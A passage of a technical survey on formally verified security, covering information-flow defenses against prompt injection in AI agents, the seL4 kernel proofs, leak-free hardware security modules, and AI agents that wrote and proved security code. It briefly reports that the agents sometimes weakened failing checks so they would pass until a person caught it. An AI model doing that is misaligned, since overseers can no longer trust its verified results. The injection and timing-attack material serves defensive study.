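| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Most of the loss now comes from the policies. ELBA's advantage with policies is uncertain because there are so few tasks, but it also appears in the larger set of attacked runs. With Opus 4.7 and one type of attack, ELBA completed 52 of 105 tasks and CaMeL completed 24. The two systems enforce different policies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checking method. ELBA also took about three times as long to run.

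These models resisted every attack in the standard test even without policies, so that test no longer measures what the policies add. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case in which any part of the agent that read an injected instruction obeyed it. In this simulation, the policies raised the number of injections Opus 4.7 resisted from 425 to all 735, but reduced the number of tasks it completed from 523 to 351.

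Many of the blocked programs do what the user wanted. In Garby and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. A rule against letting untrusted data determine where money goes blocks the transfer. LLMbda lets a program endorse such data, which means explicitly relabeling it as trusted. Garby and colleagues' agent must write its endorsements before it reads any real data. It completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, whereas CaMeL completed 67% without policies and 37.5% with them. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. It enforced only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of its lead.

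### Writing the labels

Someone also has to label which data is secret and which is trustworthy. AgentDojo has no such labels, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) infers them from the task descriptions. A firm would have to label its own files, messages and contacts, and a wrong label would invalidate the guarantee without making any check fail.

A policy written separately for each tool can express conditions that a comparison of labels cannot. But *SPA* (2026) points out that the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct and complete. For TACIT, the reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new domain, such as an airline's booking tools, takes a few hundred more. Agents can help write these domain descriptions, but a person has to review them before an untrusted agent uses them.

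Even correct labels cover only the flows the language can describe. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing channels and anything an external command does after the agent starts it. They recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox, because the types offer little protection if the administrator allows a general-purpose shell.

### Releasing part of a secret

Many programs, like the login operation, have to reveal something about a secret. Suppose the invoice amounts are secret and the firm wants to show an outside auditor only their total. The running total is secret because the program computes it from secret amounts, so the assignment rule rejects the line that copies it to the public output, even though the program is correct.

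The firm therefore needs an exception that says what the program may release. For any two batches b and b′, the requirement could be:

total(b) = total(b′) ⇒ seen(b) = seen(b′)

The auditor may learn the total but nothing else about the amounts. This property is short to state, but unlike plain noninterference, it refers to what the program is supposed to compute. It is still far from a full specification, because a program that returns double the total satisfies it.

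The exception is harder to implement when the author is untrusted. If the firm provides a function that adds up any secret list and makes the result public, the author can call it on one invoice at a time and obtain every amount. The function must therefore accept only the complete batch. Even then, the total for a batch of one invoice reveals that invoice's amount, so the firm might also require a minimum batch size.

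Endorsement needs similar limits. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that has the quarantined model classify an untrusted email, then uses the category as the subject of a reply. If the program accepts only n fixed categories, the email's author can influence the subject by at most log₂ n bits. If the program endorses any text the model returns, the email's author can write the subject. In LLMbda, endorsement relaxes only the rules about trust, and Garby and colleagues proved that it cannot be used to leak secrets.

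### Booking the wrong flight

None of these checks establishes that an agent does what the user asked. Odersky and colleagues say that TACIT does not address correctness. In their tests with simulated airline customers, MiniMax M2.5, the best of the three models, completed 61.0% of tasks when it wrote checked Scala programs, compared with 58.4% when it called the tools directly. The type checks did not reduce its performance, but it still failed almost four in ten tasks with them.

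In the airline tools, the function that searches for direct flights takes an origin, a destination and a date, all as text, so a program that swaps the two cities or searches the wrong day passes the check. The function that cancels a booking takes a reservation number, also as text, so any reservation number has the right type. If the agent is permitted to read the customer's bookings and cancel one of them, cancelling the wrong one breaks no flow rule.

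Separate types for origins and destinations would catch a program that swaps the two, but not a misunderstanding of the request. To catch that, the checker would need a formula describing the flight this customer wants, and somebody would have to write a new one for each request. Odersky and colleagues chose types partly because such precise specifications are often unavailable or impractical.

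## The seL4 kernel: a functional proof, then proofs of integrity and confidentiality

A precise specification can be worth the effort for a small program that many others depend on, even if few people would write one for every flight booking. An operating system's kernel is such a program, since a fault in it can undo every protection in the rest of the system. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that its developers keep as small as possible. It runs threads, manages memory, passes messages and controls access, while device drivers run as ordinary programs above it. The developers, at the Australian research centre NICTA, first proved that its 8,700 lines of C meet a functional specification. They then proved integrity and confidentiality for the same kernel, so its records show how much effort each kind of proof took. The untrusted authors here are the people who write the programs that run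 on the kernel, not its developers.

### From abstract specification to machine code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three layers and compare them in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Later work added the compiled binary as a fourth. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the layers differ.

| Layer | Size | How the scheduler chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Any runnable thread, or the idle thread |
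| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from a 5,700-line Haskell prototype | The first runnable thread in a set of queues, starting with the highest priority |
| C code | 8,700 lines | The same search, using arrays and linked lists |
| Binary | Compiled from the C code | The same search, in machine instructions |

The 2009 theorem is a refinement theorem. For any starting state s and any sequence of events e, such as system calls and interrupts, it establishes that

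results(C code, s, e) ⊆ results(abstract specification, s, e)

Klein and colleagues proved this in two stages, first from the abstract specification to the executable one, then from the executable one to the C code. In each stage they defined when a state of the lower layer represents a state of the upper one. For instance, the abstract specification uses a tree to record which permissions derive from which others, and the lower layers store that tree as a linked list. They then showed that every step the lower layer takes matches a step the upper layer allows, and that the resulting states still correspond.

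The proof makes no assumptions about the programs that run on the kernel. It models a user program as able to arbitrarily change any memory it can access and make any system call with any arguments. If the proof's other assumptions hold, then no program can crash the kernel, send it into an endless loop, or take it over with a malformed request.

Verification also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had already found. Many were typos or missing checks. In one place, the code tested for an absent interrupt by comparing with a null value, although the hardware signals "none" with 255.

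The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a later proof that the binary refines the C code, which removes this assumption. That proof uses a different proof assistant and automatic solvers, so no single tool checks the whole chain of proofs. The work uncovered no compiler errors, only small mismatches between how the compiler interprets C and how the researchers modelled it.

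### Integrity

A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification lets one program overwrite another's data. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011) that seL4's specification does not allow this.

In seL4, a program can use an object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for it. The kernel stores the capabilities, so a program can't forge one. A running system may contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so Sewell and colleagues group the programs and objects into components and summarise the capabilities in a policy, a diagram showing which components may read from, write to or send messages to which others.

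Let authority(s) be the permissions that exist in state s. If a kernel call on behalf of some component takes the system from s to s′, the theorem is, in simplified form:

authority(s) ⊆ policy ⇒ authority(s′) ⊆ policy, and every change from s to s′ is one the policy allows

The part about authority(s′) is called authority confinement. It ensures that the condition holds again for the next call, so the guarantee extends to any number of calls.

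Suppose the firm runs the invoice program as one component and its payroll as another. The policy lets the invoice program read the page that contains the batch and write the page for the total. The payroll data stays unchanged whatever code the invoice program contains and whatever calls it makes, but the total may still be wrong.

The theorem doesn't cover policies that are too permissive. The component making the call must not have complete control over another component, because it could then act through that component. Components that can pass capabilities to each other must be treated as a single component, because otherwise either could acquire permissions that the policy doesn't give it. A trusted component may have more power than these rules allow, but someone then has to verify its code separately.

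Sewell and colleagues found no violation during this proof and did not change the kernel. An earlier proof had already exposed a few access-control errors in the specification, such as "read-only" thread permissions that made little sense.

### Confidentiality

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues published the confidentiality proof in 2013, in another paper titled *seL4*. They assume that all programs above the kernel are malicious and work together, and that the attacker knows all the code and the configuration, lacking only the contents of the partitions (isolated groups of programs) that the policy keeps secret from it.

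The theorem is a form of noninterference, so it compares two runs. Write s ~P t if partition P can observe no difference between the states s and t, and let Q be the partition that is running. The core of the theorem concerns any single step from s to s′ and from t to t′:

s ~P t, s ~Scheduler t, and (if the policy lets information flow from Q to P) s ~Q t ⇒ s′ ~P t′

What P can observe after a step depends only on what it could observe before, on the scheduler's data, and, where the policy permits, on Q. If the two runs start with different payroll data, the invoice program observes the same thing in both.

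seL4 does not guarantee this in every configuration. It is a general-purpose kernel, and several of its features let information pass between partitions. The attempt to prove the theorem exposed some of these channels, including a few that surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years.

| Feature | How it can leak | What the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | The next partition to run depends on what the threads in other partitions are doing | A fixed rotation of partitions with fixed time slices |
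| Deletion | The kernel destroys an object when the last capability for it disappears, so one partition can notice whether another still holds one | A spare copy of every shared capability, stored where no partition can reach it |
| Interrupts | The kernel does not separate the interrupts of different partitions | Only the timer interrupt is on, and drivers poll their devices |
| Synchronous messages | The sender waits until the receiver is ready, and so learns something about it | The policy must treat such a channel as a two-way flow |
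| Direct memory access | Devices read and write memory without going through the kernel | Switched off |

The fixed rotation was the only change to the C code, apart from one small change to make the proof easier. Within its own partition, a program can still create and delete objects, send messages and share memory, and a whole copy of Linux can run there.

### Why the free choices had to go

The proof also required a change to the abstract specification. The 2009 version led to the same refinement paradox as the account list. It let the scheduler choose any runnable thread, so a kernel that chose between two threads based on a bit of payroll data would have been a valid refinement.

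The solution was a form of noninterference that refinement preserves. Let A(s) be the set of results that the specification allows from state s, and seen(r) what the observer sees of result r. The requirement is:

for all s, t with public(s) = public(t), all r in A(s) and all r′ in A(t): seen(r) = seen(r′)

If t is the same state as s, then all the results allowed from s must look alike to the observer, so the specification can't leave any visible choice open. If the code C refines the specification A, then C(s) ⊆ A(s), so any two results of the code are also allowed by the specification and satisfy the same requirement. Refinement would not preserve a weaker requirement that only the *set* of possible views be independent of the secret, as Clarkson and Schneider's example showed.

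Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every free choice whose result was visible to a partition. Some were less obvious than the scheduler's. For example, the kernel made some visible decisions based on details of its memory that the abstract specification left out. The team replaced each free choice with a placeholder and filled the placeholders in two ways. One version of the specification keeps the original freedom, which allows for other implementations later. The other uses abstract versions of what the executable specification does, and the confidentiality proof applies to this version. It still leaves a few choices free, such as how the kernel numbers certain address spaces internally, because their results are never visible to a partition.

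The argument leaves some observations out:

- The requirement permits leaks through termination, as Volpano and colleagues' rules do. For seL4, the functional proof closes this gap by showing that every kernel call returns.
- Nothing outside the model counts as seen. Murray and colleagues imagine a port of seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads and forgets to clear. One partition could leave a message there for the next, and the proof might still hold.
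- Time is not in the model either, except as a count of timer ticks.

If the kernel had read such a hidden register and passed its value to a partition, the proof would have caught the leak, because the value would have looked like a free choice visible to that partition.

The integrity proof needed none of this, because integrity is a property of single runs and refinement preserves it. To prove confidentiality, a narrow property, the developers wrote a fuller functional specification. It determines everything a partition can observe, except time and whatever else the model omits.

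### What each proof cost

Klein and colleagues published a full account of the effort in 2014. They reconstructed the figures for the security proofs week by week and got somewhat lower numbers than the 10 and 51 person-months in the original papers. Their figures for the kernel, the functional proof and the binary are rough estimates.

| Work | Effort | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years | none |
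| Functional proof, from specification to C | 20.5 person-years, including 9 for tools and libraries | 165,000, or about 200,000 with libraries and generated proofs |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 7.4 person-months | 10,500 |
| Confidentiality | 40.7 person-months | 27,756 |
| Proof about the binary | 2 person-years | not reported |

Removing free choices from the specification and repairing the functional proof afterwards took 18.5 person-months, nearly half of the work on confidentiality. The new scheduler took 1.8 person-months and the confidentiality proof took 20.4.

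Together, the two security proofs took about four person-years, a fifth of what the functional proof took. This ratio doesn't show how much work narrow properties take without a functional proof, because both security proofs are about the abstract specification, which is a third the size of the C code in the same notation, and rely on the refinement theorem to transfer the results to the code. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving integrity directly about the C code would have taken about ten times as long, and that confidentiality would have taken at least 20 person-years. Nobody has tested these estimates, and they come from people with an interest in the value of the functional proof.

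Dropping seL4's functional specification would probably have saved much less work than the specification's size suggests. The first refinement step took eight person-years, of which 80% went into invariants and 20% into showing that the two layers correspond. Many of the hardest invariants concern deletion. Before the kernel reuses a piece of memory, it checks that one permission has no others derived from it. To show that this quick check is enough, the developers had to prove that no stale pointer to the memory survives anywhere in the system. A proof of integrity alone would need the same fact, because a kernel that writes through a stale pointer can change any component's data. The integrity theorem takes these invariants as given, since the functional proof had already established them.

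Confinement can take less work to prove when the enforcing mechanism is as simple as vWasm's short checks before each memory access. But seL4 creates, shares, revokes and destroys permissions while programs run, and its proofs must cover all of those operations.

Another way to save effort is to prove security for a model of the kernel instead of its code. INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel for isolating programs, has a machine-checked proof of information-flow security for a detailed model that its developers wrote by hand. According to Murray and colleagues, only a careful informal argument connects this model to the code, so the proof could miss an implementation error.

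Changing the kernel also takes effort. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that a new system call combining a few existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. An optimisation that created permissions on the fly changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel, and verifying it again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. By 2014, the kernel had 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. This much effort is tolerable for a kernel of under 10,000 lines that many systems share, but hardly for an application that changes every week.

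### Assumptions and timing channels

The theorems cover a single processor core and still assume that the hardware matches its model. They also assume, without proof, that the kernel's start-up code (about 1,200 lines), a few hundred lines of assembly code, and its cache handling are correct. These assumptions are reasonable when the developers want the kernel to work. If the kernel came from an untrusted author, the unproved assembly and start-up code would be the obvious places to hide something malicious.

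The largest gap in the confidentiality theorem is that it does not cover timing. seL4 postpones interrupts while it handles a system call, so a partition that makes a call just before its time slice ends can delay the next partition, which may be able to measure the delay. A separate binary-analysis tool calculated that the longest uninterruptible stretch of a system call on one ARM board takes at most 436 microseconds, while the longest that the developers observed took 81 microseconds. If the next partition had a clock accurate to a microsecond, the calculated limit would allow fewer than 437 distinguishable delays, or just under nine bits of information per switch between partitions.

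Murray and colleagues suggest closing this channel by refusing system calls near the end of each time slice, using the calculated limit to decide how early to stop. A resource bound would then repair a gap in a confidentiality proof. Caches also leak through timing and are harder to deal with. The kernel could empty the cache at every switch or give each partition its own share, but both slow the system down. Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and they recommend reducing the channels' capacity to suit the risk, much as Lampson did in 1973. Their theorem therefore protects best against programs that have no access to a clock.

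### Untrusted programs above a verified kernel

Because the kernel is specified so closely, the programs above it need much less specification. Sewell and colleagues use the example of a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different secrecy levels, and must never let information pass between the networks. The component that forwards the traffic is a complete copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code that nobody could realistically verify. It is therefore treated as untrusted and can access only one of the networks during its lifetime. When the user switches networks, a small manager destroys this copy, starts a fresh one, and connects it to the other network.

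The integrity theorem limits what the Linux component can change, even if no one examines its code. The manager's code does need a proof because the manager has access to both networks, but the code is small. Sewell and colleagues did not yet have a confidentiality theorem or a proof that the system starts in the right configuration. The confidentiality theorem followed in 2013, and later work on a verified initialiser addressed the starting configuration.

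In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) apply the same division of labour to a security gateway, which decides whether to let a web request through. The full specification says that the gateway accepts a request if and only if the session is within its rate limit and at least one of eight rules matches the request's path and method and the user's role and permissions. A verified parser generator turns a 245-line description into about 4,000 lines of C, and an automatic solver proves that the code makes the specified decision for every policy, request and session. Adding a rule for an existing path requires no new proof.

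This takes far less effort per line than seL4, but it works only because the policy language is limited and can't, for instance, match paths with wildcards. The language could still express the complete access-control list, with 420 distinct paths, of OPNsense 19.1.7, an open-source firewall.

On seL4, the gate runs alongside several unverified components, including the one that logs users in. The kernel's isolation ensures that every request passes through the gate and that no other component can tamper with the gate. An attacker who takes over the login component can't alter the gate's code or rules, but can label their own session as an administrator's. The gate will then correctly apply its rules and let the attacker's requests through.

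## Hardware security modules proved to reveal nothing beyond their specification

The largest gap in seL4's confidentiality proof was timing, which depends on the processor as well as the code. Researchers at MIT have closed that gap for much smaller systems, hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM is a separate device, with its own processor and memory, that holds secrets and carries out a few commands for a host computer. Certificate authorities use HSMs to sign certificates, and cloud providers use them to guard customers' PIN-protected backup keys. An attacker who takes over the host can send commands to the HSM but should not be able to extract its secrets.

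Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022), in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, present Knox, a framework for proving that an HSM's circuit and software together reveal nothing beyond what a short functional specification allows. Their running example is a backup device that stores a secret, a PIN and a count of wrong guesses. The store command saves a new secret and PIN and sets the count to zero. The retrieve command takes a guess and does the following:

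1. If the count is 10 or more, it returns "No more guesses".
2. If the guess equals the PIN, it sets the count to zero and returns the secret.
3. Otherwise it adds 1 to the count and returns "Incorrect PIN".

This is a full specification of the answers, since every command has exactly one answer in every state. Knox accepts only specifications of this kind. But the specification doesn't mention time, so under ordinary refinement the device could still leak the PIN through its delays, like the account-listing program that waits. Adding the exact finishing time to the specification would prevent this, but that time would change with every new compiler or processor. Knox instead keeps the specification as it is and uses a stricter definition of refinement.

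### The device, the specification and the emulator

The definition, information-preserving refinement (IPR), compares two set-ups. In the first, four wires connect the host to the real circuit, two for input and two for output. The host can set the input wires and read the output wires on every clock cycle. An honest host follows a driver, a program that translates commands into signals. For the store command, the driver sends a command number, the PIN and the secret, bit by bit, then waits for an acknowledgement. A hostile host can ignore the driver and send any signals.

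In the second set-up, the specification replaces the circuit. An honest host calls store and retrieve directly. A hostile host still communicates over wires, so a program called the emulator produces the signals. The emulator receives the host's input and can call the specification's commands, but it cannot read the stored PIN, secret or count.

IPR holds if there is an emulator for which no host can tell the two set-ups apart, even one that switches between the driver and the raw wires. For the hostile host, the requirement in simplified form is:

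there is an emulator E such that, for all states s and all inputs i₁, …, iₙ:
wires(circuit, s, i₁ … iₙ) = wires(E with the specification, s, i₁ … iₙ)

Here wires(…) is the list of output signals on each of the n cycles, so a reply that comes one cycle late counts as a different output. The same emulator must work for every state, so its author can't build a particular PIN into it.

An attacker who can learn something by running a program against the real device's wires could learn the same thing by running it against the emulator, because the signals are identical. The emulator gets all its information by calling the specification's commands, which the attacker could also call. The device therefore leaks nothing beyond what the specification allows. For example, if the specification allows ten wrong guesses, an attacker cannot get an eleventh through any sequence of signals.

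As with the login operation, plain noninterference is the wrong requirement here. IPR is closer to the exception for the auditor who may see only the invoice total. If the emulator's calls return the same answers in two states, the signals must also be the same in both. The specification's answers already define what may be revealed, so nobody has to write the exception separately.

### A wrong guess that takes longer

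*Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) describes a version of retrieve that compares the guess with the PIN using strcmp, a standard C function that stops at the first difference. If the PIN is 1337, the device checks one digit before rejecting 0000 but two before rejecting 1234, so the reply to 1234 takes longer.

An attacker can use this to find the PIN one digit at a time. Each wrong digit uses up a guess, but a correct one does not, because the same guess also tests the next digit. Ten guesses therefore allow nine wrong digits in total, which is enough to find 715 of the 10,000 four-digit PINs. The chance of success rises from 0.1% to 7.15%, even though the device enforces the guess limit and every answer it gives is correct.

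The proof fails because no emulator can reproduce these delays. The real device rejects the guess 1234 after one digit if the PIN is 5678, but after three if the PIN is 1299. The specification returns "Incorrect PIN" in both cases, so the emulator, which has only the guess and this response, cannot determine which delay to use. If the device always compares all four digits, the emulator can wait a fixed number of cycles and then send the error.

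Athalye and colleagues build the emulator from a second copy of the circuit, filled with dummy data. When the copy finishes its comparison, the emulator reads the guess from the copy's memory, calls retrieve, and writes the answer into the copy. Knox then runs the circuit and the emulator side by side, treating the stored data and the inputs as unknowns, and uses an automatic solver to check that their outputs agree on every cycle. Like the eBPF verifier, Knox stops following a path when an earlier state covers the current one. The developer must guide the search, but bad guidance can only slow the proof or make it fail.

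### Faults that an ordinary functional proof would miss

Knox caught a fault in the backup device that involved no visible delay. The compiled code took slightly longer to save the increased count after a wrong guess than to save the zero after a right one. An attacker could send a guess and cut the power between those two moments, so that a wrong guess left the count unchanged and the right one reset it. The attacker could make nine ordinary guesses, try every possible PIN while cutting the power this way, and then have a fresh set of guesses. The code gave correct answers and was crash safe, meaning that an interrupted command either took full effect or had no effect. But it violated IPR because the device eventually revealed more than ten guesses' worth of information.

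Further examples came from a password hasher, which combines a password with a stored secret and returns a hash, and a code token, which generates the six-digit codes people use to log in.

| Device | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Password hasher | The code branched on which of two memory areas held the current data | The timing showed whether the device had done an odd or even number of hash operations |
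| Password hasher | The hashing circuit read an address before the processor had set it | The circuit could receive an unintended command at start-up |
| Code token | A remainder operation took longer for some numbers | The timing gave information about the longer number behind the six-digit code |
| Code token | The compiler moved one write to memory ahead of another | A crash at the wrong moment could leave bad data in use |

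The specification has to permit harmless timing differences. The code token stores the last timestamp it received and rejects any earlier one, and the time this comparison takes depends on the stored timestamp. The proof succeeds because the specification includes an audit command that returns that timestamp, so the emulator can look it up and match the delay. A developer can add a similar command that reveals the number of wrong guesses, for example. Everything the device may leak must then appear in the specification, where a reader can object to it.

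*Ironclad Apps* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2014) had earlier tried to combine functional correctness with limits on leakage. It presented four applications built on a verified kernel, verified drivers and verified cryptographic libraries. The security proofs used noninterference with explicit exceptions for what a program could release, but they covered only the software and did not rule out timing leaks. One application was a password hasher, like Knox's. Its proof treated the key as secret and incoming passwords as public, so the theorem did not prevent the hasher from revealing one customer's password to another. Under IPR, the Knox hasher can't reveal earlier passwords, because no command in its specification returns them.

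### Parfait and public-key signatures

Knox compares the specification with the circuit in one step, which is too large for the solver when the device uses public-key cryptography. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents Parfait, which divides the proof among five levels: the specification, a program in Low\* (a C-like language embedded in F\*), C, assembly code and the circuit. The paper proves that information-preserving refinement (IPR) is transitive, so if each level is an IPR of the one above it, the circuit is an IPR of the specification.

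At the first four levels, a command is a single step with no duration. The proof accounts for time only at the circuit level, where signing one message takes tens of millions of cycles. Parfait runs the assembly code and the circuit side by side and regularly proves that their registers and memory match, so the solver can check many small queries instead of one infeasible query.

The check at the circuit level matters because a program written to take constant time may not do so on a real machine. HACL\*, the verified cryptographic library that Parfait reuses, assumes multiplication takes the same time for all numbers, which is false on a common ARM processor. A compiler can also introduce a branch on a secret into carefully written code, as Athalye's thesis reports for the encryption scheme Kyber compiled with Clang. Parfait avoids such assumptions by checking the particular program on the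 particular circuit. The signing device's developers did have to change how it handles errors. Because the specification has a single result for failure, the device always computes a whole signature and blanks it out if any check failed.

| Device | Specification | Hardware | Software | Proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN backup (Knox) | 32 | 2,670 | 190 | 470 | 3.6 hours |
| Password hasher (Knox) | 5 | 3,020 | 240 | 650 | 1.3 hours |
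| Code token (Knox) | 10 | 2,950 | 360 | 830 | 0.9 hours |
| Certificate signer (Parfait) | 40 | 13,500 | 2,300 | 810 | 80 hours |
| Password hasher (Parfait) | 30 | 13,500 | 1,000 | 510 | 0.1 hours |

The first four columns of figures give lines of code. The specification counts exclude the definitions of standard cryptographic functions, and the Parfait proof counts exclude HACL\*'s own proofs. Each device also needs a driver of about 80 to 110 lines, which the user must trust.

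The developers don't report how long they worked on Knox or on Parfait's first signer, which they built alongside the framework. Once Parfait existed, they added the password hasher in two hours and moved the devices to a second processor in another two, but they had just written the tools. The signer's low speed is a bigger drawback. It produces 1.1 signatures per second, while two commercial devices produce about 13. Most of the difference comes from CompCert, the verified compiler. The same code produces 8.1 signatures per second when compiled with GCC, an ordinary compiler.

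### What a hostile designer could still do

Both projects assume a hostile host and a developer who makes mistakes. Most of the argument carries over to a hostile developer, because the user relies on the specification and driver and doesn't have to read the circuit or its software. For example, Parfait's signing device uses a fresh secret number, called a nonce, for each signature, and anyone who learns the nonce can calculate the signing key from the signature. If the author could choose the nonces, they could pick ones that an accomplice can predict, and a single signature would then give away the key. Parfait's specification computes the nonce from a second key and a counter, so the author can't choose it.

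The same rule excludes devices with true random number generators. The developers suggest using a pseudo-random generator that the host seeds instead, and Zhao (2024) defines a version of IPR that allows true randomness. As with the randomly ordered account list, the user would then have to trust the source of the random numbers.

The proofs treat each wire as either high or low on each cycle, so they leave out power use, electromagnetic radiation, temperature and physical tampering. This is reasonable against a remote attacker, who can't measure such things, but a hostile developer could make the device draw more power when a digit of the PIN is odd, and an accomplice with a meter could detect it. The proofs also cover only the description of the circuit, so they don't rule out a manufacturer building something else.

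In Knox, a person has to read the emulator and confirm that it is efficient, because the security definition doesn't require this. If a device leaked its private signing key, a dishonest developer could supply an emulator that calculates the key from the public one by brute force. That emulator would satisfy the definition, but the proof would be useless because a real attacker couldn't do the calculation in any practical amount of time. The published emulators are easy to check, since they do about as much work per cycle as the circuit itself, but with a hostile author this is another review that the user can't skip.

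Parfait also relies on several proof tools that have no machine-checked connection to one another, and on a Low\* compiler that its developers verified only partly and on paper. A device proved to satisfy IPR also inherits any faults in its specification. If a specification permitted the PKCS#11 attack, in which the device decrypts its own exported key, a device proved to match that specification would permit it too.

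### Small command sets

The method depends on a specification short enough for a person to read and complete enough to answer all of the emulator's queries. A specification with four commands meets this requirement, but one for a general-purpose operating system would not, since the system's outputs depend on whatever programs people run on it. Each device also runs only one application, handles one command at a time, and uses a simple processor. Knox's devices reset most of the circuit after each command, so the proof has to consider little state left over from the previous one. Athalye and colleagues expect that fast processors, which reorder instructions and execute some before knowing whether they are needed, would require new techniques.

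One way past this limit is to prove each processor once against a contract that specifies what its timing may reveal, and then prove software against that contract. Parfait's developers noted in 2024 that nobody had yet proved a whole system this way, from specification to circuit. *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026) develops methods for the hardware proofs. Such a contract would not cover the software's purpose, so it would be a narrow property of the processor, and proofs of each device's full specification could rely on it.

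## Security software written by AI agents and proved to different depths

Proofs like seL4's take specialists years, so they mostly cover small programs that rarely change. In 2026, several groups gave the work to AI agents. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software that agents both wrote and proved, including cryptographic algorithms, the network protocols TLS, SSH and IKEv2, a messaging client and a certificate authority. A person wrote one small part, an 1,800-line hash map, along with its specification.

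The code is in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for verification. GNATprove turns SPARK code and its annotations into proof obligations and passes them to automatic solvers. It proved all 49,280 obligations for the collection, 5,039 of them for the hash map. The agents, first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, started from a published standard or a plain-language description and wrote the tests, specifications, code and loop invariants. When GNATprove could not prove an obligation, the agent had to work out whether the code was wrong, an annotation was missing or the solver had reached its limit, and then try again. The solvers could not prove two kinds of obligation, so the agents proved those in Isabelle. A human supervisor chose between designs and reviewed the specifications, but wrote no code or proofs. The agents sometimes weakened a failing check to make it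 pass, and a person had to catch this.

### Two depths of proof

For most modules, GNATprove proved only a narrow property, the absence of run-time errors, which means that arithmetic never overflows and the code never reads or writes outside an array or uses a variable before setting it.

Some modules also have a functional correctness proof against a ghost model, which is code that exists only for the proof. For X25519, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, the ghost model defines arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 directly, and the proof shows that the fast implementation always gives the same result. For algorithms like this, the specification is full with respect to input and output.

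| Module | What GNATprove proved | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 (hashes) | Functional correctness | Official test vectors |
| AES (encryption), X25519 | Functional correctness | Official test vectors, timing tests |
| Ed25519 (signatures) | No run-time errors | Official test vectors, timing tests |
| ML-KEM, FrodoKEM (post-quantum key exchange) | No run-time errors | Official test vectors, timing tests |
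| ML-DSA (post-quantum signatures) | No run-time errors | Official test vectors |
| XMSS, LMS/HSS (post-quantum signatures) | No run-time errors; for LMS/HSS, also that a new key's first signature verifies | Official test vectors, reference implementations |
| IKEv2, TLS 1.3 with the messaging client, SSH | No run-time errors | Connections to independent programs such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness of the parsers; no run-time errors elsewhere | Unit tests |

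Test vectors are inputs published together with their correct outputs. "Post-quantum" describes algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

Philipp explains that functional correctness was proved only for the algorithms whose mathematics is simple enough to model. None of the post-quantum schemes has a proof that it computes the right function, and none of the protocols has a proof that it follows its standard or is secure. The messaging client therefore runs on TLS code that has been proved never to overflow a buffer, but not to reject an impostor's server.

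The total of 49,280 obligations does not show this difference. The human-specified hash map, which is proved functionally correct, has about 2.8 obligations per line of code, while the SSH program has about 0.3.

### An encoder that was right for one variant

FrodoKEM comes in three sizes, with messages of 128, 192 and 256 bits. An encoder spreads the message over 64 numbers, so it must put two, three or four bits into each. The agent's encoder always used two. It had no run-time errors, so it passed GNATprove's checks for them, and it also passed the test vectors for the smallest size. The vectors for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

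The agent proved only that FrodoKEM has no run-time errors, so there was no specification of the encoder to be wrong, although Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. Proving the code against a full specification taken from the standard would have exposed the encoder's defect. But if the agent had misread the standard and written the specification from its misreading, the proof would still have succeeded.

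A short, loose specification would also have been enough, namely that decoding an encoded message gives the message back:

for all m: decode(encode(m)) = m

Sixty-four numbers with two bits each hold only 128 bits, so no decoder could recover a 192-bit message from them, and the proof would have failed. The formula would still hold if the encoder and decoder both used the same wrong bit order. Proving a general property such as confinement or noninterference would not have revealed either mistake.

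### Two swapped fields in SSH

After an SSH key exchange, both sides derive several keys from four values: the shared secret K, a hash H of the exchange, a letter X that distinguishes the keys, and a session identifier. With ∥ for joining values together, the standard requires

HASH(K ∥ H ∥ X ∥ session_id)

and the agent's program computed

HASH(K ∥ X ∥ H ∥ session_id)

GNATprove accepted the program, and the handshake succeeded because that step doesn't use the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, the most common implementation of SSH. If the agent had tested the program only against another copy of the same program, both copies would have made the same mistake and the test would have passed.

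Proving narrow properties would not have caught the swap, since it does not break confinement, noninterference or a resource bound. Philipp plans to add a protocol verifier that can prove secrecy and authentication, but notes that it would miss this defect too. Proving the code against the full specification of the key derivation, which is the one-line formula above, would have caught the swap as long as whoever wrote the specification copied the standard correctly. Philipp therefore suggests that standards bodies publish specifications in a form that proof tools can read.

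### Timing and other things outside the proofs

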